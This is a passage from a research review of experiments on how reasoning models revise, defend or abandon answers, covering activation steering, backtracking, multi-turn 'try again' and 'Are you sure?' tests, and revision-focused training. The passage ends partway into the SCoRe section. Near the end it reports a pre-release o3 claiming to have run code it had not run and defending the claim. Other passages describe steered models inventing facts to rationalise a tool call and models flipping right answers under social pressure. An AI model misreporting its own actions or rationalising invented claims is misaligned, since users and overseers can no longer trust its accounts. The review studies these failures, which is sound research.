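Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how models choose an action rather than an answer, specifically whether to call a tool, such as a weather service or a search function, in response to a request. They tested two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL, that include requests for which no tool is suitable.

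A probe on the activations just before the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would call a tool, with an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random case with a tool call higher than a random case without one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The early prediction agreed with the prediction at the end of the trace over 80% of the time.

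A probe may predict the model's choice without detecting a decision. If the user asks for a song and the only tool sets the volume, the request itself makes a tool call unlikely, and the probe may be detecting only that mismatch. Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore steered the models along the difference between cases with and without a tool call. They report that this reversed between 7% and 79% of choices, depending on the model and benchmark. The table gives the percentage reversed at the strongest setting, out of 100 cases for each direction. GLM-Z1-9B had no non-reasoning mode in these tests.

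| Model and benchmark | Call prevented, with reasoning | Call prevented, without | Call induced, with reasoning | Call induced, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49 | 18 | 62 | 29 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26 | 20 | 53 | 27 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11 | – | 21 | – |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58 | – | 79 | – |

Steering with an unrelated direction of similar size reversed none of the choices, so general disruption can't explain the effect. Qwen3-4B was easier to steer when it wrote a reasoning trace. But the steering was applied to every token the model wrote, so longer traces also received more steering.

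In the song example, Qwen3-4B normally responded that it could not play music. Under steering, it wrote in its reasoning trace that the tool only adjusted the volume and that the user might want the song anyway, then gave setting the volume to 100 as the correct action.

Two language models, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared the steered responses with the normal ones and sorted the differences into six categories. They agreed on the category of 161 responses in which steering had induced a tool call. By their labels, 108 (67%) invented facts, default values or user intentions, and 48 (30%) acknowledged an obstacle but dismissed it with a weak argument. They also agreed on 88 responses in which steering had prevented a call. Only 4 of those invented support, and most of the rest hesitated at length or wavered between the two choices.

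This asymmetry probably comes from the task, because a model has to supply something the user didn't provide to call an unsuitable tool or one for which it lacks information, but only needs some doubt to decline a call. The judges also knew which response was steered and in which direction, which may have influenced their labels.

With these reservations, this experiment is the closest evidence here of a model defending a choice rather than merely persisting with it, because the model's reasoning supports the choice with claims that the request does not justify. However, the experimenters imposed the choice instead of using an earlier output of the model, and they kept pushing the model towards it while it wrote its reasons. The experiment shows that a model can rationalise a choice in its trace that did not come from its reasoning, but it does not measure how often models do this for their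 own wrong answers.

Models without reasoning training rationalise in the same way. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, steered five ordinary Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models on yes-or-no tasks. In one example, steering made a model accept a sentence about Lionel Messi that it had correctly rejected, and the model justified its new answer by stating that Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the models stated true premises and drew a conclusion that did not follow. Cox and colleagues point out that their steering, too, acts on the tokens of the final answer, so part of its effect may bypass the reasoning. When they tried the method on one reasoning model, they had some success in predicting its answer in advance but little in changing it. The contrast with Esakkiraja and colleagues' results may be due to the models, the tasks or the strength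 of the steering, so it doesn't show that reasoning training makes models more or less likely to defend a choice.

### Confidence and backtracking

Much of the text a model writes after a probe can read its answer may be unnecessary, so backtracking might be only a habit of style. Boppana and colleagues tested this by having Gemini label each step in DeepSeek-R1's MMLU-Redux traces as backtracking, a sudden realisation, a reconsideration or none of these. They conclude that the first three occur almost exclusively in traces where the probe shows large shifts in the model's belief.

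Their figures support the weaker claim that turning points are more common when the model is less certain, but also occur when its confidence is constantly high. Turning points made up 2.0% of the steps in the 215 traces with constantly high confidence and 4.5% of the steps in the others. Backtracking alone made up 0.1% and 0.3%, respectively. If traces in the two groups were equally long, about a quarter of all turning points would have occurred in the confident group.

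The timing of reconsiderations relative to changes in the probe's prediction is less clear. In DeepSeek-R1's traces on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were twice as likely in the ten steps after a large change as at other times. Boppana and colleagues did not find this pattern on GPQA-Diamond, and in GPT-OSS the turning points tended to come before the change. The results also depended heavily on the window size and what counted as a large change.

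Cheng and colleagues tested whether confidence can cause backtracking. The three 32-billion-parameter models stated an answer about eight times per trace on average, although most of the traces they counted contained only one distinct answer. The next word after an answer was a backtracking word such as "Wait" at least half the time when that answer was not the last in the trace, and about 2% of the time or less when it was.

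Cheng and colleagues looked for what distinguishes the two cases. To compute a confidence direction, they had the model complete a sentence rating its confidence from 0 to 9 after each candidate answer, then subtracted the average activations for low ratings from those for high ratings. They also computed a commitment direction, the difference in activations between the last candidate answer in a trace and earlier ones. The table shows the difference in effect between adding each direction and subtracting it.

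| Model | Backtracking, confidence direction | Backtracking, commitment direction | Stated confidence, confidence direction | Stated confidence, commitment direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 58.5 points | 55.6 points | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 64.5 points | 64.1 points | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 74.4 points | 81.4 points | 6.1 | 0.6 |

The backtracking columns are in percentage points of probability that the next word is a backtracking word, and the stated-confidence columns use the 0–9 scale. Both directions controlled backtracking about equally well, but the commitment direction had little effect on stated confidence. It may mainly affect word choice, because its negative end corresponded to words such as "However" and "But". The confidence direction seems to act earlier, on something that influences both the model's confidence rating and its decision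 to continue.

When Cheng and colleagues added the confidence direction continuously after an intermediate answer, the models wrote about 1,300 fewer tokens and stated 4.2 fewer answers on average. When they subtracted it, the models wrote about 2,500 more tokens and stated 4.8 more answers. They chose strengths that left accuracy roughly unchanged. Models can also commit to an answer without confidence. In some traces, the model settled for an answer because it had already worked on the problem for so long.

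### Why doubt may not improve the answer

Backtracking can reflect real uncertainty without changing overall accuracy. Suppose a model has high confidence in its answers to 60 of 100 questions, and 57 of those answers are right. It has low confidence in its other 40 answers, of which 20 are right, and it backtracks on all 40. If backtracking corrects 5 of the 20 wrong answers but makes 5 of the 20 right ones wrong, the model still has 77 right answers.

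Backtracking in this example tracks uncertainty perfectly. Traces with backtracking are right 50% of the time, and traces without it are right 95% of the time. D'Aliberti and Ribeiro found similar gaps in mathematics, but in this example backtracking does not lower accuracy. Uncertainty indicates that an answer may be wrong but does not identify the right one, so accuracy rises only if the model can also tell a good answer from a bad one when it reconsiders. Often it reaches the same answer again, as in the confirmatory checks that Kang and colleagues counted.

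Uncertainty also doesn't help with the three questions that the model got wrong but was sure about, because nothing prompts it to look again. Cheng and colleagues found evidence of this in Olmo 3 and Qwen3, where activations further along the confidence direction were associated with stopping even in traces that ended with a wrong answer.

Some doubt seems useful, particularly early in the trace. When Cheng and colleagues added a little confidence from the first token, traces became 8% to 20% shorter, but Olmo 3's accuracy on AIME 2026 fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. Waiting 5,000 tokens before adding it brought accuracy back to 79.2%. These accuracy differences amount to a handful of traces, and waiting slightly reduced the distilled model's accuracy.

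### Errors corrected without comment

A network may also detect an error that its reasoning trace never mentions. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted arithmetic errors such as "3 + 4 = 6" in the traces of three distilled DeepSeek models and Qwen3-4B. They then checked separately whether the trace's conclusion and the final answer written after it were right.

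On GSM8K problems, the distilled models reached a wrong conclusion in the trace and then gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases. They corrected the error within the trace in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected it within the trace in 42.7% of cases and only in the final answer in 20.1%. A study of the traces alone would count many of these cases as persistence in the error, even though the final answer was right.

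Phan and colleagues tested whether the models were ignoring the trace and solving the problem again by hiding the question so that only the flawed trace remained, and the pattern persisted. They then computed what they call a critique vector by subtracting the average activations during normal final answers from those during the silent corrections. Adding the vector raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy after planted errors on GSM8K from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%. In a separate test of finding errors in written solutions, adding the vector raised the share of errors located by about five percentage points, but it sometimes made models reject correct solutions. On two years of ordinary AIME problems, no model gained more than two problems out of 30 in either year, so the vector helped most when an error was certain to be present.

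Silent correction was also rare when the mistakes were the models' own. On GSM8K and MATH-500 without planted errors, the published shares imply that the final answer corrected at most 11% of the wrong conclusions. Tsui found something similar when models reviewed natural errors in a user's message. The signal that responds to a planted "3 + 4 = 6" may be weak or absent for a model's own mistakes, since the same network assigned them enough probability to produce them.

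A model can change its answer without a written trace. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) studied Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before producing each word. The study recorded the model's preferred option after each of 30 passes on 260 multiple-choice questions. In 32% of cases, the preferred option stayed the same for at least three passes and then changed. Accuracy was 34% higher in these cases than in the rest, and 52% of the changes ended at the right answer. The abandoned option was usually the wrong one closest in meaning to the question. These results come from one small model on a purpose-built test, but they show that a network can drop a first guess without having learned to write phrases like "Wait".

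### Comparisons with models that lack reasoning training

Most of these experiments used only finished reasoning models, so they can't show what the training changed. Li, Yang and colleagues (*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, 2026) compared three Qwen2.5 models with versions that DeepSeek made from the same family by distillation. At each step, they estimated from the activations whether the model favoured the right answer and checked whether that answer had appeared in the text. They calculated the share of steps on which the two matched.

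Distillation had no consistent effect. The average match stayed at 72% at 7 billion parameters, rose from 50% to 56% at 14 billion, and fell from 66% to 56% at 32 billion. The fall at 32 billion comes almost entirely from one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, where the match dropped from 90% to 23%. Without that benchmark, the average goes from 62% to 61%. All nine models in the study scored either about 90% or below 26% on MMLU-Pro, which suggests a problem with the measurement there. Li and colleagues also tracked only the right answer, so their method would miss a model that had settled on a wrong one.

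*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) computed a backtracking direction from a base model's activations and added it to the activations of the reasoning-trained version. The trained model then backtracked about as readily as it did with a direction computed from its own activations. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. The base model therefore already represented something that the trained model uses to start backtracking, and training appears to have connected it to the behaviour. This fits the finding that reinforcement learning amplifies revision words that base models already use. The result suggests that training makes models reconsider more readily, but it doesn't show that they correct more answers than they spoil by doing so.

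The kind of training may also matter. In Olmo 3 and Qwen3, which both had reinforcement learning, a candidate answer's position along Cheng and colleagues' confidence direction correlated with whether the model stopped there (0.49 and 0.64, out of a possible 0.87). In the distilled model this correlation was zero, although position along the direction was still associated with a lower probability of backtracking words. Reinforcement learning might strengthen the link between confidence and stopping, while distillation might mainly teach the model to produce backtracking words. The three models differ in too many other ways to establish this, and Cheng and colleagues propose measuring the direction at successive stages of one model's training.

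## Experiments and reports on answers given in earlier turns

When a user replies to a model's answer, the model gets another chance to revise it. Revising a delivered answer differs in two ways from revising a step in a reasoning trace.

The first difference is that RLVR on single questions can reward backtracking inside the trace but gives the model no practice at revising an answer it has already given. Nothing the model might write after a user's reply affects the reward. Developers may add other training that includes conversations.

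The second difference is that some chat systems remove the reasoning traces from earlier turns. The model then can't look for the error in them, so it must solve the problem again or rely on its earlier answer.

In some experiments, models repeat wrong answers no matter how many times the user asks them to try again, and in others they abandon right answers because the user asks whether they are sure.

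### Repeating an answer after "try again"

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, gave models up to five turns to solve a problem. After each wrong answer, the model received a message such as "Let's try again", and a right answer ended the exchange. They counted how many of the answers the model had not given in an earlier turn.

The researchers trained a model by reinforcement learning on single questions, then looked at the problems it still got wrong after five turns. On about 70% of these problems, it had given the same answer all five times. This figure excludes problems the model solved on a later attempt, so it doesn't measure how often the model corrected its mistakes.

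Liu and colleagues compared public models from before and after reinforcement learning to see whether training had caused the repetition. The share of distinct answers was lower after training in every pair. The table gives this share, in per cent, for one pair per training algorithm. DAPO and Dr. GRPO are variants of GRPO.

| Algorithm | Model size | Distinct answers before | Distinct answers after |
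|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 32 billion | 78.0 | 65.7 |
| Dr. GRPO | 1.5 billion | 38.0 | 15.4 |
| GRPO | 0.5 billion | 34.0 | 24.3 |
| PPO | 7 billion | 57.6 | 51.7 |

In one published example, a model tried several values for an unknown in a repeating letter code before it received single-turn training, all of them wrong. After the training, it set up the equation X − 3 = −1 and repeated the same derivation and wrong answer in every turn.

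These comparisons are some of the most direct evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more likely to stick to answers it has already given. But varied answers aren't necessarily better, since a model that is guessing will also vary its answers. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct solved 10.9% of the mathematics problems within five attempts before single-turn training and 74.8% afterwards. The problems that a trained model still gets wrong may also be the ones on which it strongly favours a particular mistake.

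### Why a narrow distribution repeats itself

Liu and colleagues explain the repetition through the spread of probability over a model's possible answers. Let q(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y to a question. The chance that two independent answers are identical, called the collision probability, is

Coll = Σ q(y)².

The entropy H = −Σ q(y) ln q(y) measures how widely the probability is spread, and the two quantities satisfy

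Coll ≥ exp(−H).

Suppose a model gives answer A with probability 0.9 and answer B with probability 0.1. Two independent answers then match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The entropy is about 0.325, and exp(−0.325) is about 0.72, so the collision probability is above the bound, as it must be. If both answers have probability 0.5, the collision probability and the bound are both exactly 0.5. Training that lowers entropy, as reinforcement learning did for the openings of Countdown solutions, therefore raises the minimum rate of repetition. (The appendix also offers a "tighter" formula, but it is mistaken, because it gives 0.5 for every distribution over two answers.)

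The derivation assumes that the model draws each answer from the same distribution, regardless of the conversation so far. Under that assumption, a model that gives one wrong answer 93% of the time will give it five times in a row in about 70% of cases. A model could therefore repeat itself as much as Liu and colleagues found by answering the same question again each time, without being influenced by its earlier answers.

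A model's earlier answers in a conversation are part of its input, which could make it repeat them more or less often than independent sampling would. An experimenter could test this by comparing the answers from five turns of one conversation with those from five separate conversations about the same problem. If answers repeated more often within the single conversation, the earlier answers would be part of the cause.

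### Training a model to try something else

The same researchers then trained models on whole exchanges with a method they call Unary Feedback as Observation (UFO). "Unary" means the model receives only one kind of feedback.

1. The model answers a mathematics problem.
2. If the answer is wrong, the software adds a request to try again, and the model answers with its earlier attempts in view.
3. The exchange ends when the model gives the right answer or runs out of turns.
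4. The model receives a reward that is larger for an earlier success and smaller if it has repeated itself.

Leaving aside a small penalty for badly formatted answers, the reward for success on turn t is

R = γᵗ − λ(1 − E/T),

where γ is a number below 1, T is the number of turns used, E is the number of distinct answers, and λ sets the size of the repetition penalty. With γ = 0.5, a right answer is worth 0.5 on the first turn and 0.125 on the third. If the model reached the third turn by giving the same wrong answer twice, E/T is 2/3 and it also loses λ/3.

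A model can do much better if it avoids repeating answers that failed. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question with probability 0.2 and two wrong answers with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3. At least one of five independent attempts will be right 67% of the time. If the model never repeats a failed answer, it will get the right answer by the third attempt.

The table shows the percentage of mathematics problems that each model solved within five attempts.

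| Model | Before training | After single-turn training | After five-turn UFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.9 | 74.8 | 83.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.3 | 79.7 | 88.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.4 | 85.1 | 93.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.3 | 53.9 | 64.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50.8 | 86.7 | 92.2 |

UFO added between 5.5 and 10.9 points here, and Liu and colleagues report gains of up to 14% over single-turn training. First-attempt accuracy did not fall. Halving the reward with each turn reduced the number of attempts by about 10% compared with other reward schedules, at a similar success rate. With the repetition penalty, the share of answers that were new rose from 80% to over 90% during training.

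The software stops at the first right answer, and the scores count a problem as solved if any attempt is right. This answer-key rule also inflated the early results for self-correction. Here it means that the model sees "try again" only after a wrong answer, so the experiment doesn't show how a trained model would respond if a user sent that message after a right answer.

Elimination could account for much of the gain on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, where UFO raised the 3B Qwen model's score from 66.8% to 85.2%. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that never repeated an option would always succeed within five attempts, even if it knew nothing about the subject. The mathematics problems leave much less room for elimination, and there the feedback message raised peak performance by over 8% compared with a blank prompt. UFO thus seems to teach small models to use feedback that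 an answer is wrong, but this doesn't show whether they can detect the error themselves.

### Answers given before the question is complete

Users often supply the details of a request gradually, so an answer that was reasonable early in a conversation may be wrong by the end. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested this by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces. In one example, the user first asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

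The researchers simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six tasks, including programming, database queries and school arithmetic. A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instructions per turn. The researchers also gave the models the same pieces as a list in a single message. Models kept an average of 95.1% of their normal performance with the list, but their performance fell by an average of 39% in the gradual conversations.

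Reasoning training did not prevent the fall in performance. OpenAI's o3 kept 64.1% of its normal performance and DeepSeek-R1 kept 60.8%, while the other 13 models averaged 60.8%. On the arithmetic problems, o3 fell from 81.6% to 63.1% and R1 from 95.5% to 67.3%. Their responses were about a third longer than the other models' responses. Laban and colleagues suggest that longer responses introduce more assumptions, which the model may later treat as part of the user's request.

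Models scored lower when they answered early. In programming and arithmetic, they averaged 30.9 out of 100 when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. For o3, the scores were 21.0 and 68.0. A right answer ended the conversation, so models that answered early did worse despite having more chances to succeed. But the researchers did not control when a model answered, so part of the gap may come from differences between the problems.

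Later answers also grew as models built on earlier ones. Even entirely correct programs were 27% longer on average when the instructions came gradually over a conversation than when they came all at once. This suggests that the models often patched a first draft instead of starting again.

An additional test comes closer to isolating the effect of the earlier text. At the end of some conversations, the user restated every piece of information in one message. This raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6, but it scored 90.9 when it received the same list with no conversation before it. GPT-4o-mini scored 66.5 with the conversation and 84.4 without it. The final message contained everything the models needed, so the remaining gap of 14 to 18 points must come from what preceded it, which included their own earlier answers. Neither model has had reasoning training.

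### Following good and bad drafts alike

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, attribute most of these failures to the model's own earlier responses. They use "contextual inertia" to mean the tendency to keep following previous reasoning after new information has made it invalid. They tested both conversations that add information and conversations in which the user corrects wrong details they gave earlier.

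In one of their examples, a user asked for the cost of John's physical therapy. He went twice a week for six weeks, for two hours each time. Before the user gave the price, the model made up the claim that insurance covers 80% of the cost. The user then said that an hour cost $125. The right total is 24 × $125 = $3,000, but the model applied its invented discount and answered $600.

Chen and colleagues collected wrong final answers to problems that the models usually solved when given all the information at once. They used GPT-4o to classify where each failure began. It attributed between 70% and 90% of the failures to a wrong or misleading earlier response, and the rest to a new mistake in the last turn. For the reasoning models o3 and GPT-5-mini, it attributed more than 70% to earlier responses.

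They also had GPT-4o rate how closely the reasoning in each final response resembled the reasoning in the previous one. Most ratings were high, and their distribution was nearly the same whether the conversation ended in a right or wrong answer. They conclude that models follow good and bad drafts indiscriminately. Ratings from a second judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, showed the same pattern.

The way the conversations were sorted weakens this conclusion. A history counted as good if it led to a right final answer, even when the model got there by abandoning a bad draft. Putting these cases in the "good" group lowers that group's average similarity and leaves the "bad" group with the cases in which the model failed to recover. This could hide real differences in how models treat good and bad drafts. A better test would judge each draft before the model wrote its final response.

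The earlier text made a correct continuation less likely, but models could often still solve the problem. When information arrived gradually, the success rate of a single attempt fell by over 20% on average, while the chance of at least one success in eight attempts fell by less than 7%.

### Training against the model's own best answer

Chen and colleagues use this retained ability in a training method called Reinforcement Learning with Single-Turn Anchors (RLSTA). They select conversations in which the model does worse than it would if it had received all the information in one message. The model then writes several new final responses, and each receives the reward

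R = Rᵥ + αRₛ.

Rᵥ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. Rₛ is the geometric mean of the per-token probabilities that the original model would assign to the response if it had seen only the complete question. A response that depends on the invented insurance discount should have a low Rₛ, because nothing in the complete question suggests a discount. The weight α is small enough that a right answer always receives a positive advantage.

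The researchers trained small models on school arithmetic and compared RLSTA with ordinary GRPO, which used the same conversations but rewarded only correct answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Added" means the user supplied information gradually, and "corrected" means the user replaced wrong details.

| Model and task | Before training | GRPO | RLSTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic, added | 63.8 | 80.3 | 85.7 |
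| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic, corrected | 66.9 | 83.6 | 82.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, programming, added | 31.2 | 33.6 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, arithmetic, added | 77.2 | 83.9 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, arithmetic, corrected | 81.4 | 88.2 | 89.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, programming, added | 37.0 | 47.2 | 55.2 |

GRPO alone, with a reward for right answers at the end of a conversation, produced much of the improvement in arithmetic. This supports the idea that single-turn training leaves a gap. Adding the anchor usually improved results further, and the anchor without the reward for right answers achieved results similar to the full method.

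After RLSTA, models followed their previous response less closely in conversations that had led to wrong answers, but still followed it closely in conversations that had led to right ones. Accuracy on single questions hardly changed, so better first attempts don't explain the gains. This is good evidence that training can make revision more selective.

The improvement also carried over to reasoning mode. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with its reasoning trace switched off, then tested it with the trace switched on. Its average score over the three tasks rose from 76.1% to 88.4%. Evidently, a small amount of practice with conversations could still improve a model that had already had reasoning training.

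### Giving way when a user asks "Are you sure?"

The opposite fault appears when users challenge an answer without giving any information about the question. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, introduced a test called FlipFlop, in which a model answers a classification question, the user challenges the answer, and the model confirms or changes it. They ran 67,640 of these conversations with ten models, none of which had reasoning training. The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17%.

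Asking "Are you sure?" led models to change 27.3% of their answers, while saying "I don't think so, are you sure?" led them to change 57.3%. The second message adds disagreement but gives no reason for it.

Every model changed wrong answers more often than right ones, so the changes were not entirely arbitrary. The table also includes d′, the measure of sensitivity that Kou and colleagues used for the word "wait". It is zero if a model changes right and wrong answers equally often. The d′ values are approximate because they are calculated from published rates that are averages over different tasks and challenges.

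| Model | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | d′ | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10.4% | 30.3% | 0.74 | −6.4 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 54.9% | 79.7% | 0.71 | −19.7 |
| Claude 1.3 | 59.9% | 71.4% | 0.31 | −35.1 |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 9.7% | 12.5% | 0.15 | −5.5 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo changed right answers five times as often as GPT-4 but distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well. PaLM 2 Bison kept nearly all its answers and hardly distinguished between them. How often a model changes its answers therefore doesn't reliably indicate how well it distinguishes right ones from wrong ones. Even GPT-4 lost accuracy, because it started with far more right answers than wrong ones and so made more answers wrong than it corrected.

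In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) applied more persistent pressure to nine reasoning models. The models answered four-option questions from 39 subjects. When a model's first answer was right, it received eight challenges in random order, including "Are you sure?", an insult, a claim that most people disagree, and a suggestion of a specific wrong answer.

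The table shows results for seven of the models, along with GPT-4o, which has had no reasoning training. The first column is calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Right answers kept through all eight challenges | Average accuracy after challenges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 94% | 98.9% |
| Grok-4.1 | 86% | 97.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 96.5% |
| Qwen3 | 80% | 95.0% |
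| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 89.9% |
| Claude 4.5 | 48% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | – | 91.3% |

Li and colleagues also used a consistency score in which a failure in an early round lowers the score more than failures in all the later rounds combined. Eight of the nine reasoning models scored significantly higher than GPT-4o on it, although the differences were small to moderate. Claude 4.5 was the exception, even though it gave the most correct answers at the start.

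The comparison doesn't show that reasoning training caused the greater consistency, because GPT-4o is an older model that differs from the others in many ways. The range in consistency among the reasoning models is also wider than the gap between most of them and GPT-4o. Other parts of a model's training, such as how it learns to respond to disagreement, may matter more than whether it writes a reasoning trace.

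The test also measures only the break rate, so a model that never changed an answer would get a perfect score. Li and colleagues note that several models were more accurate after the challenges than before, and suggest that the models used the extra turns to recover from errors. Their design can't support this, because models were challenged only on questions they had first answered correctly. The later accuracy is higher because it covers only those questions.

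### Why a changed answer need not be a reconsidered one

If a model changes its answer after a challenge, it may have checked its work and found a mistake, or it may have changed the answer only because it was challenged. The new answer alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

Claude 4.5 gave at least one wrong answer under pressure on 347 questions. On 173 of them it stayed wrong for two or more rounds and then returned to the right answer, and on 94 it switched back and forth at least three times. None of the eight messages contained an argument about the question, so the models had no new evidence for changing their answers in either direction. The most effective challenge overall named a wrong option but gave no reason to prefer it.

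Li and colleagues sort the failures into types such as "self-doubt" and "social conformity", which they define largely by the message that came before the change. For example, they classify an answer abandoned after "Are you sure?" as self-doubt and one abandoned after "Most people disagree with this" as social conformity. The labels therefore describe what triggered a change and are weak evidence about what produced it inside the model.

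The same researchers, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), found stronger evidence in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* by comparing models' reasoning traces with their answers. They pressured models over several turns and examined the point at which a right answer became wrong. In about half of these cases, the trace still supported the right answer while the model gave a wrong one. A separate language model agreed with 86% of these labels. The right answer was the most probable token at the answer position in 84% of such cases.

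In these conversations, the model changed its answer although its reasoning had given it no grounds to do so. A count of changed answers would still include these cases. Phan and colleagues found the reverse in silent corrections, where the trace reached a wrong conclusion but the final answer that followed was right.

With reasoning switched off, the share of cases in which the model stated the right answer before giving the wrong one fell to between 11% and 15%. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning creates the gap, since they compared the same models in both modes. Part of the difference may arise because a model without a trace has much less text in which to state the right answer first. The effect was strong in Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B but weak in Gemma 4 31B. A simple defence that tied the answer to the trace made the problem worse.

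A challenge can also contain an argument, and then changing the answer might be reasonable even if the new answer is wrong. *Who Flips?* (2026) separates the effect of argument from that of social pressure by showing a model a coherent case for a wrong option without saying that the user disagrees. It still tests only whether models abandon right answers.

The findings on persistence and on giving way conflict less than they seem to, because the studies tested different kinds of answers. Liu and colleagues sent "try again" only after wrong answers and found too few changes, while Li and colleagues challenged only right answers and found too many. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right and changes 10% of its answers when challenged, whether they are right or wrong. It would look stubborn in a test of only the wrong answers, because it would keep 18 of the 20, and too compliant in a test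 of only the right ones, because it would needlessly change 8 of the 80. Both results would reflect the same fault, that the model's changes don't depend on whether its answers are right.

The tasks also differ. A multiple-choice question supplies other answers, and a challenge may name one, but on an open mathematics problem the model has to work out a different answer itself. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, Gemma both favoured its own visible answer and gave too much weight to criticism on a single task.

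To identify reconsideration, an experimenter would have to send the same neutral message after right and wrong answers and check whether the model's new reasoning describes a real fault in the old answer. Sampling fresh answers to the same questions would show how often answers change by chance.

### Defending claims about earlier actions

Models sometimes defend an earlier answer by inventing support for it. In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have taken actions it had not taken, such as running code, and justified these claims when questioned.

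Transluce hypothesized several causes. One is that a reward for right answers gives a model no incentive to report that it could not do something. Another is that the model no longer has access to its earlier reasoning trace. If a user asks how it obtained a number, it has to answer without any record of what happened, and a plausible invention may be a more probable output than "I don't know". Testing these hypotheses would require versions of the same model that differ only in the reward or in whether earlier traces remain available.

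A measure of honesty about earlier output should count false admissions as well as missing ones. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports both for a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI trained to confess its mistakes. In five tests of hallucination, the model invented something and admitted it in 39.2% of cases, invented something and failed to admit it in 2.9%, and confessed to an invention it had not made in 11%. It therefore admitted about 93% of its inventions, but made a false confession in about a fifth of the cases in which it had invented nothing.

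## Trials of training that rewards revision

In the experiments with "try again" messages and single-turn anchors, training on whole conversations made models less likely to repeat a failed answer or follow a bad draft. Other researchers have built training methods around revision itself. These trials are informative because the researchers choose what the reward favours and can compare the same model before and after training. But better results after revision could come from correcting more wrong answers, spoiling fewer right ones or making better first attempts, and a model that learns to revise one kind of output may not get better at revising another.

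### Why examples of correction were not enough

The simplest way to teach a model to revise is to show it examples. Kumar and colleagues tried this with Gemini 1.5 Flash before they developed SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning). They had the model answer MATH problems, told it to correct any errors, and had it answer again. They then built two training sets from its answers. The first, which follows an older method called STaR, kept only the exchanges in which the model corrected a wrong answer. The second, Pair-SFT, paired a wrong answer with a separate right answer to the same problem, as if the model had corrected itself. They also made a larger version of each set by adding examples in which both answers were right, to teach the model when to leave an answer alone.

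The table compares the results with SCoRe's, with all figures in per cent. The repair rate is the share of wrong first answers that the model corrected, and the break rate is the share of right first answers that it made wrong. Both rates are calculated from the published counts.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Repair rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 9.7 | 30.0 |
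| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 12.1 | 35.4 |
| STaR, with right-to-right examples | 53.6 | 54.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 11.3 | 6.9 |
| Pair-SFT, with right-to-right examples | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 14.5 | 2.3 |

Training on successful repairs alone made the model change more answers, both right and wrong. Adding right-to-right examples made it change fewer of both, and with Pair-SFT it stopped changing answers altogether. These examples mostly taught the model how often to change an answer rather than which answers to change.

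Kumar and colleagues identify two causes. One is a mismatch between the mistakes in the training data, which the original model made, and the mistakes the model makes later. They tested the Pair-SFT model on a fixed set of the original model's first attempts and on new first attempts it made during training. As training went on, it corrected more of the fixed attempts, even on problems outside the training data, but fewer of its own. The same mismatch may explain why imitating repairs did not help the student models that Kang and colleagues trained.

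The other cause is collapse, in which the model learns to make no real change. Kumar and colleagues compared the text of the two attempts and found that the fine-tuned models often made no edits. Reinforcement learning alone did not prevent this. When the researchers rewarded only correct second attempts, repeating a correct first answer earned the same reward as fixing a wrong one. Both attempts improved, but the gap between them did not grow, and the model soon stopped proposing different answers.

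### How SCoRe rewards a change

SCoRe trains the model in two stages.

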